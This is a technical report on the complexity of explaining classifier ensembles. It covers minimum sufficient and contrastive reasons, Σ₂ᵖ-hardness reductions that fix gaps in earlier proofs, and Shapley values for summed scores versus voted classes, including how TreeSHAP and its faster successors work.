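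*Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (Jin and Mao, 2026) reduces the running time for n numbers of size at most Δ to roughly n + Δ, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of Δ. The classic table takes up to about n²Δ steps. When the numbers are long, the best methods still take time exponential in n. Horowitz and Sahni's 1974 method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which for 100 numbers is roughly 13 days at a billion steps per second. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026) lowers the exponent to slightly below n/2.

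The table also works for an ensemble. Suppose each of k linear classifiers has whole-number weights between −W and W. An entry now records k sums, one for each classifier. With n features, each sum can take at most nW + 1 different values, so the table has at most

(nW + 1)^k

entries. The program starts with the fixed features, adds the free ones one at a time, and finally turns each list of sums into votes. What it stores in an entry depends on the question:

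- To check a sufficient reason, it records whether any completion reaches these sums.
- To find the smallest contrastive reason, it leaves all features free and records the fewest changes that reach them.
- To compute a completion share, it counts the completions that reach them.
- To compute the Shapley value of a feature, it records their total probability separately for each number of revealed features. It treats every other feature both as revealed, with its value from x, and as unrevealed, with a random value. It then compares the votes with the chosen feature revealed and unrevealed.

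All four questions therefore take polynomial time for each fixed k if W is small. The Shapley table is up to n times larger than the others. Bassan and colleagues use a table of this kind only for the Shapley values of a single classifier, but extending it to k classifiers requires only the extra sums. The result for checking also follows from a standard fact about integer programs, which are problems of finding whole numbers that satisfy linear conditions. *On Integer Programming, Discrepancy, and Convolution* (Jansen and Rohwedder, 2018) explains that these programs take polynomial time when the number of conditions is constant and the coefficients are small.

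With 100 features, two classifiers and 8-bit weights (W = 127), the table has at most 12,701², or about 1.6 × 10⁸, entries. Updating all of them once per feature takes about 16 seconds at a billion updates per second. A third classifier raises the maximum to about 2 × 10¹² entries. With two classifiers but seven-digit weights, the maximum is about 10¹⁸. Rounding the weights to 8 bits makes the table manageable, but the explanation then applies to the rounded ensemble, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

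The running time of newer algorithms depends much less on the number of features. *Subset Sum and Integer Programming Feasibility Test in Near-Optimal Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy d linear conditions with coefficients up to N. It takes about n + N^(d+ε) steps, where ε is any fixed positive number. Each vote pattern of k classifiers gives k such conditions, so the algorithm can check sufficient reasons. A follow-up paper, *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost $N^{2d}$ Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, 2026), also minimizes an objective. If the objective counts the changed features, the best solution is the smallest contrastive reason. Minimizing roughly doubles the exponent of N and requires solving one ordinary linear program. The hidden constants in both running times depend on d and ε, so these results don't show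 that the algorithms would beat a simple table in practice.

The exponent in the running time probably has to grow with the number of classifiers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that solving integer programs with d equations requires an exponent of order d, apart from smaller factors, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three literals. An ensemble of 4d − 1 linear classifiers can encode d equations over yes-or-no variables. For each equation, one classifier tests whether the sum is at least the target and another tests whether it is at most the target. Together they cast two yes votes if the equation holds and one otherwise. The other 2d − 1 classifiers always vote no. A majority is 2d votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all d equations hold.

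This also explains why short weights didn't help in the earlier construction, which turns a formula into a vote of linear classifiers. The number of classifiers grows with the formula, so 50 terms need 99 of them. Even without the 49 constant ones, the limit on the table for 100 features is 101⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁰, entries. For checking sufficient reasons and finding the smallest contrastive reason, the results fit together as follows:

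| | Fixed number of classifiers | Any number of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Short weights | polynomial time | hard |
| Long weights | hard from two classifiers on | hard |

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows the same pattern for Shapley values of binarized neural networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1. A majority vote of k linear classifiers with such weights is a binarized network with one hidden layer of k neurons. Computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for each fixed width but is hard for a single hidden layer of unlimited width. The paper also gives a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for narrow networks whose neurons have low thresholds. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 once three of its inputs have the right values, the algorithm only has to count up to three.

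### Adding scores instead of votes

The hardness of checking and of finding contrastive reasons also disappears if the ensemble adds the classifiers' raw scores instead of their votes. A sum of linear functions is linear, so

(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + (w_k · x + b_k) = (w₁ + … + w_k) · x + (b₁ + … + b_k),

where wᵢ is the list of weights of classifier i, and wᵢ · x is the sum of its weights times the feature values. The whole ensemble is one linear classifier, however many models it contains. A program can check sufficient reasons and find the smallest sufficient and contrastive ones by sorting the features. Computing completion shares remains #P-complete if the weights are long, as Barceló and colleagues showed for a single classifier.

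In the subset-sum example, adding the scores of f₁ and f₂ cancels all the weights and leaves 7½ − 8½ = −1. The combined model therefore outputs 0 on every input, while the vote outputs 1 on seven of the eight. The two thresholds inside the base models allow the ensemble to detect a sum of exactly 8.

Averaging probabilities falls between these two cases. A logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score s into the probability p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the ensemble outputs 1 when the average probability is at least ½. With two logistic regressions, this happens exactly when their scores add up to at least 0, because p(−s) = 1 − p(s). The sum of the scores is also linear, so two logistic regressions combined in this way are as easy to explain as one linear classifier.

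The problem is hard again with three models. Suppose we multiply the weights and constants of f₁ and f₂ by 4 and add a third model whose score is always 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73. If the sum is exactly 8, f₁ and f₂ both score −2 and give probabilities of about 0.12 each. The average of the three probabilities is about 0.32, so the output is 0. For any other sum, either f₁ or f₂ gives a probability of at least 0.88, which brings the average to at least 0.53 and the output to 1.

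## How hard is it to find the smallest sufficient reason?

Finding a minimum sufficient reason belongs to Σ₂ᵖ because a program has to choose a set of at most d features and then check it against every completion. Either step can be hard without the other, depending on the model:

| | Checking a set is easy | Checking a set is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the set is easy** | one linear classifier: P | neural additive model: in Δ₂ᵖ |
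| **Choosing the set is hard** | one decision tree: NP-complete | forest: Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A subset-minimal reason, which a program can find by dropping features one at a time, avoids the difficult choice.

### One tree: a hard choice with an easy check

The proof for a single tree uses vertex cover again. Take a graph and an input in which every node's feature is 1. The tree goes through the nodes in some order and moves on as long as the features are 1. At the first 0, it outputs 1 exactly when all later neighbours of that node are 1. For the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, the tree is:

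- if x₁ = 0, output x₂;
- else if x₂ = 0, output x₃;
- else if x₃ = 0, output x₄;
- else output 1.

A vertex cover is a sufficient reason because, if the first 0 is at a node outside the cover, all of that node's neighbours are in the cover and keep the value 1. A set that misses an edge is not sufficient, because setting both ends of that edge to 0 and everything else to 1 changes the output. The minimum sufficient reason is therefore the same size as the smallest vertex cover, which here has two nodes, for example {2, 3}.

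Audemard and colleagues use this tree and state, not quite correctly, that it outputs 1 exactly when every edge has an end with the value 1. The input 0100 gets the output 1, although both ends of the edge 3–4 are 0. This mistake doesn't affect the argument above.

### A gap in the proof for forests

For forests, Audemard and colleagues start from a list of clauses (ORs of literals) that cannot all be true at once. Deciding whether some k or fewer of these clauses also cannot all be true at once is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Each clause cᵢ gets a new feature yᵢ that switches it on, and the forest computes the OR of all the terms yᵢ ∧ ¬cᵢ, so it outputs 1 when some switched-on clause is false. The input has all the switches on. Fixing a set of switches is then sufficient exactly when the corresponding clauses cannot all be true at once.

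The gap is that a sufficient reason can also fix the variables inside the clauses. Take

a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ ¬b.

The four clauses are contradictory only when taken together, so a reason made only of switches needs four features. But if a = b = 1 in the input, the last clause is false, and fixing y₄, a and b is enough. With three-literal clauses, there is always a sufficient reason with at most four features, however many clauses a contradiction requires.

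Bassan and colleagues found this gap, and found the same one in a 2021 proof by Huang and colleagues. The gap left the theorem without a valid proof but did not show that the theorem was false.

### Why the published repair fails

The repair by Bassan and colleagues starts from a problem called shortest implicant core. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) gives a version whose input is a formula φ, written as an OR of ANDs, and a set X of literals that guarantees φ is true. The task is to decide whether some set of at most d literals from X is enough to guarantee this. Bassan and colleagues take X to be the literals of one of the ANDs in φ.

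This looks almost the same as finding a minimum sufficient reason, but φ may contain features outside X. Consider

φ = (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ z) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ ¬z)

with X = {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}. All four literals are necessary. An input to a classifier must also give z a value, however, and then three features are enough: x₁, x₂ and z if z = 1, or x₃, x₄ and z if z = 0. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022) describes the same obstacle and gives a separate hardness proof for general logical formulas. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues avoided it by joining several copies of φ with ANDs, each copy with its own outside features. The result is no longer an OR of ANDs, so the construction that turns formulas into ensembles doesn't apply to it.

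Bassan and colleagues try to remove the features outside X. They assume that every term except X has at most a constant number of literals. They claim to build, in polynomial time, a formula that uses only the features in X and for which exactly the same subsets of X are guarantees.

This can't be possible unless P = NP. Let ψ(z) be any OR of three-literal terms, and apply the method to

φ = ψ(z) ∨ x₁, with X = {x₁}.

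The empty set guarantees φ exactly when ψ is a tautology. The new formula would contain only x₁, so a program could solve the coNP-complete problem of whether ψ is a tautology by trying x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1.

The mistake is in how the proof handles a term with outside features. It looks for a small group of other terms that together cover all values of those features, but the other terms may bring in further outside features. For example, z₁ ∨ (¬z₁ ∧ z₂) has a term for each value of z₁, yet it is false when z₁ = z₂ = 0. Requiring the group to cover the new features as well doesn't help, because the group may then have to be large. The formula

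z₁ ∨ (¬z₁ ∧ z₂) ∨ (¬z₂ ∧ z₃) ∨ … ∨ (¬z₉ ∧ z₁₀) ∨ ¬z₁₀

is a tautology only if all eleven terms are present, while the proof considers groups of at most four for terms with two outside literals. As of May 2026, the proceedings page for Bassan and colleagues listed no correction.

### Too many copies to fix

We prove the theorem with a different reduction, which is original to this report. It keeps the outside features but gives each one more copies than a sufficient reason can fix. It starts from shortest implicant core with terms of constant length, which is Σ₂ᵖ-hard according to *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009). We can assume that all literals in X are positive, because features can be renamed. For a size limit d, the reduction has four steps.

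1. For each outside feature z, create d + 1 features called p and d + 1 features called q.
2. In φ, replace z by "some p is 1" and ¬z by "some q is 1", and multiply out. A term with c literals becomes at most (d + 1)^c terms.
3. For each z, add one term that is true when all its copies, both p and q, are 0.
4. In the input, set the features in X to 1 and all copies to 0.

Suppose at most d literals in X guarantee φ. Then fixing the corresponding features is sufficient for the new formula. If all copies of some z are 0, the term from step 3 is true. Otherwise, every z has a copy equal to 1. Let z be 1 if one of its p's is 1, and 0 otherwise. When z is 0, one of its q's must be 1. Some term of φ is true for these values, and so is one of the terms that replaced it.

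Now suppose a set S of at most d features is sufficient for the new formula. S can't contain all the p's or all the q's of any z. So for any values of the outside features, some completion sets one free p to 1 wherever z = 1, one free q to 1 wherever z = 0, and all other copies to 0. The new formula has the same value as φ on this completion. Therefore φ is true whenever the features that S shares with X are 1, and those features are the required subset.

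In the example with x₁ to x₄, a limit of d = 3 gives z four p's and four q's, and three features are no longer enough.

The new formula is still an OR of ANDs, so the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for votes of trees, of linear classifiers, and of any other base models that can test a partial assignment. Dick and Umans report that the smallest subset of X is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the size of the instance and ε is any small positive constant. With |X| + 1 copies of each kind, the reduction preserves the size of the smallest solution and makes the instance only polynomially larger. Approximating the smallest sufficient reason for a forest within a factor of some fixed power of the input size is therefore also hard.

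### Trees with three tests

The terms from step 3 have 2(d + 1) literals, so the corresponding trees grow with d. This leaves open whether the problem stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete for base models of constant size.

Bassan and colleagues derive that claim from the hardness of shortest implicant core with short terms, but the problem is too easy for an OR of short terms to support it. If the output is 1, some term is true, and its features form a sufficient reason. If each term has at most c literals, a smaller reason must have fewer than c features, and there are only polynomially many such sets to check. The problem is therefore in coNP, so it can't be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless coNP = Σ₂ᵖ.

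The claim is nevertheless true. A second reduction, also this report's own, uses the vote to count. It starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem: given an OR of M three-literal terms ψ(x, y), is there a setting of x₁, …, xₙ for which ψ is true whatever y is? Each xᵢ becomes two features, uᵢ for "xᵢ is 1" and vᵢ for "xᵢ is 0". The ensemble contains

- one tree for each term, with uᵢ in place of xᵢ and vᵢ in place of ¬xᵢ;
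- M identical trees for each i that output uᵢ ∨ vᵢ;
- M(n − 1) + 1 trees that always output 0.

That makes 2Mn + 1 trees, so a majority is Mn + 1 votes. In the input, every uᵢ and vᵢ is 1, and y makes at least one term true. The size limit is n.

If a suitable x exists, the features uᵢ where xᵢ = 1 and vᵢ where xᵢ = 0 form a sufficient reason. The trees for uᵢ ∨ vᵢ always supply Mn votes, and for every y, some term supplies one more. Conversely, a sufficient reason must contain uᵢ or vᵢ for every i. Otherwise a completion could set both to 0, which would leave at most M(n − 1) + M = Mn votes. With a limit of n features, the reason contains exactly one feature from each pair and nothing from y, so it describes a setting of x. Setting all the free u's and v's to 0 shows that ψ must be true for every y.

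For a small example, take ψ = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y), which is true for every y if x = 1. The ensemble has seven trees:

u ∧ y, u ∧ ¬y, v ∧ y, three copies of u ∨ v, and one that always outputs 0.

The minimum sufficient reason is {u}. Fixing u = 1 guarantees three votes from the copies and one from the first two trees, which is a majority. Fixing only v = 1 leaves only three votes when u = y = 0, and fixing only y fails when u = v = 0.

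Each tree has at most three tests. Linear classifiers with at most three non-zero weights can replace the trees, since u ∨ v is equivalent to the test u + v − ½ ≥ 0.

### Five linear classifiers, or two

Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for five linear classifiers, if the weights can have many digits. They reduce from generalized subset sum, which takes two lists of numbers and a target T, and asks whether one can choose numbers from the first list so that no selection from the second brings the total to exactly T.

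Two adjustments turn this into a question about sufficient reasons. The first fixes how many numbers are chosen. If the first list has l numbers, the proof adds a constant G to each, appends l numbers equal to G, and raises the target by lG. Choosing exactly l numbers from the longer list is then equivalent to choosing any subset of the original list.

The second adjustment is needed because a completion can also include numbers that the reason leaves free. Suppose the first list is 3 and 5, the second is 2 and 7, the target is 10, and we must choose one number from the first list. Choosing 3 fails because 3 + 7 = 10. Choosing 5 should work, but a completion could also include the 3 and reach 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The proof therefore multiplies all numbers by 2n + 1, where n is how many there are in total, and adds 1 to those in the first list. With n = 4, the lists become 28 and 46, and 18 and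 63. The target becomes 10 · 9 + 1 = 91. The combination that included the 3 now adds up to 46 + 28 + 18 = 92, so it no longer reaches the target.

The first three classifiers test whether

- the sum is below the target: 28x₁ + 46x₂ + 18x₃ + 63x₄ ≤ 90;
- the sum is above the target: 28x₁ + 46x₂ + 18x₃ + 63x₄ ≥ 92;
- enough numbers from the first list are present: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

The fourth always outputs 1, and the fifth outputs 1 only on 1111, the input to explain. A sufficient reason with one feature must come from the first list, because otherwise a completion could make the third test fail. It must also prevent the sum from equaling 91. Only {2} meets both conditions.

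The last two classifiers are unnecessary, so the same proof works for three. On every input except 1111, those two together contribute exactly one vote, so getting three votes out of five is equivalent to getting two from the first three. On 1111, the second and third classifiers already form a majority of the first three.

Two are enough if we use copies again. This argument is also this report's own, and it starts with any forest, an input with output 1 and a size limit d. An AND of three-literal clauses, with some auxiliary variables, can express that the forest outputs 0. The textbook reduction to subset sum gives each variable one number for "true" and one for "false", and pads the clauses with a few extra numbers. We let each original feature determine whether its "true" number counts, and give each remaining number d + 1 copies, all set to 0 in the input. The digits of the target allow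 only one copy of each variable's number to count, and extra digits impose the same rule on the padding.

Fixing d features can't block all copies of a number, so only the original features in a reason matter. The two classifiers from the last section together output 0 exactly when the sum equals the target, so their smallest sufficient reason is the same size as the forest's. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ensembles of k ≥ 2 linear classifiers. Checking a sufficient reason also becomes hard at k = 2.

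### A fixed number of trees

For a fixed number of trees, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes polynomial time, and only choosing the set remains hard. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is then NP-complete, as it is for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues show how to separate checking from choosing, using a known link between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it contain no contrastive reason, which means that the set shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason.

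The program first lists the combinations of leaves, as in the section on using fewer trees. For each combination that gives the other class, it records the set of features that differ from the input. Every subset-minimal contrastive reason is among these sets. Larger ones may appear too, but they don't affect the result, since any set that meets {2} also meets {1, 2}.

For the three-tree example from that section, at the input 1111, the list is

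{1, 2, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2}.

Removing the sets that contain a smaller one leaves {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. A sufficient reason must contain feature 2 and either feature 1, which is in both other sets, or features 3 and 4 together. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, and the smallest is {1, 2}. The link also works in the other direction. The smallest set that shares a feature with both of these reasons is {2}, which is the smallest contrastive reason.

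Finding a smallest set that shares an element with every set in a list is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. A program can pass the list to a solver for NP problems to determine whether d features are enough, without checking any completions during the search.

The list also makes approximation possible. A greedy program repeatedly picks the feature that occurs in the most sets that don't yet contain a picked feature. For a list of L sets, a standard bound shows that its answer is at most 1 + ln L times the minimum size. With k trees of m leaves each, L is at most m^k, so the factor is at most 1 + k ln m. For three trees with 32 leaves each, this bound is about 11.4, though the greedy answer may be much closer to the minimum. In the example, the program picks feature 1, which occurs in two of the three remaining sets, and then feature 2, which gives an answer of minimum size.

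## Why are Shapley values of boosted trees fast to compute if the problem is hard?

Programs routinely compute exact Shapley values for boosted-tree models with thousands of trees. In a benchmark in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the computation took an average of 5.6 milliseconds per input on a server processor for an ensemble of 10,000 trees with about three million leaves. It can be this fast because the programs explain the ensemble's raw score. Computing Shapley values for a vote of trees is #P-hard when the output being explained is the class, which the ensemble chooses by comparing the score with a threshold.

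### Adding the trees' values

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between expected outputs. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the summands are correlated. So if F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_k(x), then

φᵢ(F, x) = φᵢ(f₁, x) + … + φᵢ(f_k, x).

A program can therefore explain each tree separately and add the results. It doesn't have to work out how paths in different trees overlap, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees.

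In the three-tree example, T₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂ outputs 1 at the input 1111 and 1/4 on average. Its two features play the same role, so they share the difference of 3/4 equally and get 3/8 each. The same reasoning works for T₂ = x₂ ∧ x₃ and T₃ = x₁ ∨ x₄:

| Feature | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | Vote count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 27/192 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 83/192 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 11/192 |
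| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 11/192 |

Feature 3 gets three times as much credit as feature 4 for the vote count, but they get equal credit for the decision because they affect it only when x₁ = 0, and the ensemble then requires both to be 1.

The difference can be larger. The earlier classifier outputs 1 when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2 ≥ 0, and x₃ is redundant if the features are yes-or-no. At the input 111, feature 3 still has a Shapley value of 1/2 for the raw score, because it adds 1 to the score there and 1/2 on average, but its Shapley value for the class is 0.

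### From Shapley values to counting

As in the first section, Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between the actual and the average output. The reason is that revealing the features one at a time moves the expected output from v(∅) to f(x), whatever the order. If #f is the number of inputs on which f outputs 1, then under the uniform distribution

#f = 2ⁿ · ( f(x) − (φ₁ + … + φₙ) ).

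A vote of trees can encode any OR of ANDs, so a program that computes the Shapley values of the predicted class could also count the solutions of such formulas, which is #P-hard. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves this link between Shapley values and counting for every yes-or-no classifier.

For the vote count in the example, the output minus the sum of the Shapley values is 3 − 7/4 = 5/4, the average number of votes. That number is easy to compute without Shapley values, by adding the trees' averages of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Knowing the average isn't enough to work out how often at least two trees vote 1, so the hardness proof doesn't apply to the vote count.

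Explaining the predicted probability is also hard. Suppose an odd number of trees each vote −1 or +1, and let F be n times the sum of their votes. The predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^(−F)), is then always within e^(−n) of 0 or 1, so its average over all 2ⁿ inputs, multiplied by 2ⁿ, is within (2/e)ⁿ of the number of accepted inputs. This error is below 1/2 for n ≥ 3, so rounding gives the exact count.

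The distinction between score and class has caused some confusion. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) listed random forests among the models with polynomial-time Shapley values. *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) pointed out that the argument relies on linearity and so assumes a summed output, and proved #P-hardness for forests that choose a class by voting. It also called existing implementations problematic for forests used in practice. That criticism applies if a user reads the values as an explanation of the class, but the values are sound for the summed score, or for the average probability in a forest that averages.

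Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved a converse to the counting argument. If the features are independent and a program can compute the expected output for any feature probabilities p(j), Shapley values are no harder to compute than that expected output. One way to see why is to give each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. At time q, each of the other features has arrived with probability q. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore the average, over all q, of the rise in expected output when feature i arrives.

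In the example, a feature that has arrived equals 1, and one that hasn't equals 1 with probability 1/2. At time q, each of features 1, 3 and 4 therefore equals 1 with probability t = (1 + q)/2. If x₂ = 1, the ensemble outputs 1 with probability t + (1 − t)t². Before feature 2 arrives, the probability is half that, so its arrival adds

½ (t + t² − t³).

Averaging this as t goes from 1/2 to 1 gives 83/192, the value in the table. For a large voting ensemble, the hard part is computing the expected output at each q.

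Arenas and colleagues show that this part is easy for a large class of logical circuits. In these circuits, the inputs of each AND gate use separate features, so their probabilities multiply, and the inputs of each OR gate are never true together, so their probabilities add. A decision tree can be written as such a circuit because its paths exclude one another. Paths from different trees in a vote can be true together, but if there are only a few trees, a program can list the combinations of leaves, which exclude one another.

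### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of a summed score. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents it as a replacement for a method that evaluates a tree once for every set of features, which takes about L · 2ⁿ steps for a tree with L leaves and n features.

To evaluate a tree with only some features revealed, the algorithm follows x wherever the tree tests a revealed feature. At other tests it takes both branches and weights them, for example by the fraction of training samples that went each way. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all sets of the same size, so TreeSHAP can process these sets together:

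1. For each feature on the path to a leaf, it records two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if x passes the path's tests on that feature and 0 otherwise. The second, w, is the fraction of training samples that took the path's branch at those tests, multiplied together if there are several.
2. If a set S is revealed, the leaf contributes its value times the product of a for the path's features in S and w for the others. For each size s, the algorithm keeps the total of these products over all sets of s features from the path.
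3. When the path reaches a new feature, the algorithm updates the totals by the rule new(s) = w · old(s) + a · old(s − 1).
4. At the leaf, it removes each feature from the totals in turn, weights what remains by the fractions of orders, and multiplies by a − w and the leaf's value. The result is the leaf's contribution to that feature's Shapley value.

If half of the training samples take each branch of T₁, both features have a = 1 and w = 1/2 at the leaf that outputs 1. The totals for sets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1/4, 1 and 1. Without feature 1, they are 1/2 and 1. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in half of the orders, so the weighted total is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4. Multiplying by 1 − 1/2 gives 3/8, as in the table. The other leaves of T₁ output 0, so they contribute nothing.

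A path of length D needs up to D + 1 totals, and removing one feature takes about D steps. Each leaf has up to D features to remove, so T trees with L leaves each take time proportional to T · L · D². For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and depth 5, that is about 80,000 basic steps. Listing every combination of one leaf per tree in this ensemble would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

### What happens to absent features

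The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses the branch weights in these steps. An interventional version, also called background SHAP, instead replaces absent features with their values in a reference dataset and averages the model's output over the dataset's rows.

The path-dependent version can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. Suppose ten training samples consist of four with x₁ = x₂ = 1, four with x₁ = x₂ = 0, and one each of 10 and 01. Two trees compute x₁ ∧ x₂, but one tests x₁ first and the other tests x₂ first. At the input 11, the Shapley values are:

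| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The problem arises when only the lower feature is revealed. In the first tree, half of the samples have x₁ = 1, so when x₂ = 1 is revealed, the algorithm computes an expected output of 0.5. But four of the five samples with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1, so the true conditional expectation is 0.8. The two values differ because the fractions along a path depend only on the features tested higher up.

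*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP as exact, which is true for expectations defined by this walk through the tree, but these may differ from the expectations of the data. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing true conditional Shapley values is #P-hard even when the distribution is just a list of samples, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them exactly unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time.

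The interventional version gives equivalent trees the same values, since it only uses their outputs. But it combines values from different rows, so it may evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. It can also be slow if the reference dataset is large. *WOODELF*, an algorithm from *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), builds a formula that summarizes the trees and the whole reference dataset, so it doesn't have to compare every input with every reference row. With 3 million inputs and 5 million reference rows, it took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

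### Faster versions of TreeSHAP

Most later work on the path-dependent version tries to remove one or both factors of D from the running time. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) gives two algorithms that are 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast as the original. The faster one calculates many of the products in advance, but its tables grow as 2^D, so it suits shallow trees.

*Linear TreeShap* (2022) treats the totals as the coefficients of a polynomial and needs only about L · D steps per tree, without large tables. But rounding errors make it unreliable on large trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that the sum of the computed values differed from the correct total by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for trees with 10 leaves and by about 10 for trees with 10,000 leaves.

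The newest methods use the averaging over q described above. For each leaf, the quantity to average is a polynomial in q, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can find its exact average from a few well-chosen values of q. For a path with d different features, d/2 values (rounded up) are enough. TreeGrad-Shap, from *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), uses that many. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, which is exact for up to 16 different features per path. On deeper trees, they found the remaining error too small to matter in single-precision arithmetic, whereas the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32.

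| Method | Steps per tree and input, up to a constant | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | L · D² | rounding errors in very deep trees |
| Fast TreeSHAP, second version | L · D after preparation | tables of size L · 2^D |
| Linear TreeShap | L · D | rounding errors in large trees |
| TreeGrad-Shap | L · d/2 | still depends on d |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | L | may be inexact beyond 16 features per path |

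On twelve XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0. The speedup matters most to people who explain millions of predictions, since TreeSHAP already ran in polynomial time.

### Which combinations are tractable

The difficulty depends on whether the score or the class is being explained, how the definition treats absent features, and how the data are distributed. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three treatments of absent features. Baseline Shapley values replace them with those of one fixed reference input. Interventional Shapley values replace them with random ones drawn independently of the revealed features. Conditional Shapley values use the expected output given the revealed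 features. The last two are the same if the features are independent.

The distributions they consider include datasets and hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value. Together with the results of Van den Broeck and colleagues, this gives the following picture:

| Absent features | Distribution | One tree or a summed score | Class chosen by a vote |
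|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none needed | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Interventional | independent features | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Interventional | dataset | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Interventional | hidden Markov model | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Conditional | independent features | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Conditional | dataset | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Conditional | hidden Markov model | #P-hard | #P-hard |

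Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute over a dataset even if the model simply outputs one of its features. Computing a single average takes one pass through the rows, but each set of revealed features requires an average over different rows, and there are exponentially many sets.

The problem in the baseline row is hard even though there is nothing random to average over. The proof takes a formula that is an AND of clauses, adds a new feature y, and uses the construction from the section on voting to build an ensemble that outputs 1 exactly when y = 1 and all clauses are true. The input to explain is all 1s and the reference input is all 0s, so revealing different sets of features produces every possible setting of the variables. Revealing y changes the output from 0 to 1 exactly for the settings that satisfy the formula. The Shapley value of y is therefore positive if the formula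 has a solution and 0 otherwise.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* extends the tractable interventional cases to richer distributions. It represents models and distributions as tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays that a program can multiply together. Tensor trains can represent hidden Markov models and more complicated dependencies. For a single tree, the arrays track which paths to a leaf with output 1 are still possible, and computing the Shapley values amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices. Many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

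Computing interventional Shapley values for trees and tree ensembles is provably in NC², a class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. For ensembles, this can only apply to the summed score, because problems in NC² can be solved in polynomial time and explaining the voted class is #P-hard. Computing Shapley values is also #P-hard if the arrays may form any network instead of a chain.

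### What sampling can and cannot do

If an approximate answer is good enough, a program can estimate completion shares for any ensemble, however many base models it has and whatever their type. It fills in the free features at random, runs the ensemble, and records how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ after

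ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, that is 18,445 draws. The number doesn't depend on the number of features or trees, though each draw takes longer in a larger ensemble.

Sampling also works for Shapley values of the class with independent features. A program draws a random order of the features and a random input z, starts from z, and switches the features to their values in x one at a time. Each switch changes the output by −1, 0 or 1, and a feature's average change estimates its Shapley value. Because the changes have twice the range of the output, one feature needs four times as many draws, about 74,000. For 100 features, about 166,000 orders are enough for 95 percent confidence that every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value. Each order requires 101 runs of the ensemble, so the total is about 17 million.

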